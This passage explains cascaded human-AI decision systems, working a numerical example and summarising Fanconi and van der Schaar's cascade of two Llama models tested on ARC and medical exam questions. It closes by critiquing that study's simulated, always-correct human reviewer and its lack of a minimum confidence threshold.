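Operators can also try a stronger model on every flagged case and send a person only those that remain doubtful. In the example of 200 cases, the stronger model gets 145 right and 55 wrong. Suppose its own confidence signal flags 60 of its answers, including 40 of the wrong ones. If a person corrects 20 of those 40 and wrongly changes 4 of the 20 right ones, the total rises to 161. The careful person who handled all 200 cases got only 150 right, so the combination does better with less than a third of the human work.

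Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a system of this kind in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. They tested the main version, which used two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Two sets were the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The other two, MedQA and MedMCQA, consist of American and Indian medical exam questions, respectively.

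1. The small model answers, and software estimates the probability that the answer is right.
2. If that estimate is too imprecise, the case goes straight to a person.
3. If the estimate is precise and high enough, the system accepts the answer. If it is precise but low, the large model answers instead.
4. If the estimate for the large model's answer is too imprecise, the case goes to a person.

The best way to estimate the probability that the small model's answer was correct was to ask the large model and use the probability it gave to "yes". This takes much less computation than having the large model work out its own answer. Fanconi and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra computation, and compared that with the gain from switching from the small model to the large one. The cascade gained 118% more per unit on the easy ARC questions and 38% more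 on the challenging ones. It gained 6% more on MedQA and 4% less on MedMCQA, but both differences were smaller than the margin of error. When the small model judged its own answers, the cascade had no clear advantage on any of the four question sets.

They then tested the whole system, including the person, on 1,000 questions from each set. After each case that went to the person, the software used the right answer to adjust its thresholds. Fanconi and van der Schaar scored the system by the risk

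$$R=P(\text{released answer wrong})+\lambda_c\,(\text{average computing cost})+\lambda_a\,P(\text{case goes to a person}),$$

with $\lambda_a=0.1$. The cascade had a lower total risk than either model on its own for both ARC sets and MedMCQA. On MedQA it had no clear advantage, which they attribute to poor confidence estimates.

The person in this experiment was simulated and always gave the right answer. Under the risk formula, sending a case to a person adds a penalty of 0.1, so doing so is worthwhile whenever the large model's chance of being wrong is above 10%. If a real reviewer gets 25% of such cases wrong, the threshold rises to 35%. In Zöller and colleagues' data, individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases. With a reviewer who errs that often, the threshold would be 59%. A real reviewer would therefore contribute less as the last step than the published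 results show.

Another weakness of the rule for involving the person is that it depends on how precise the probability estimate is and sets no minimum for the probability itself. If the software reliably estimates that the large model's answer has a 40% chance of being right, the system releases that answer without a warning. Operators who build such a cascade should set a minimum confidence for the last model, based on the error rates of the model and the reviewers on the cases that reach this step.
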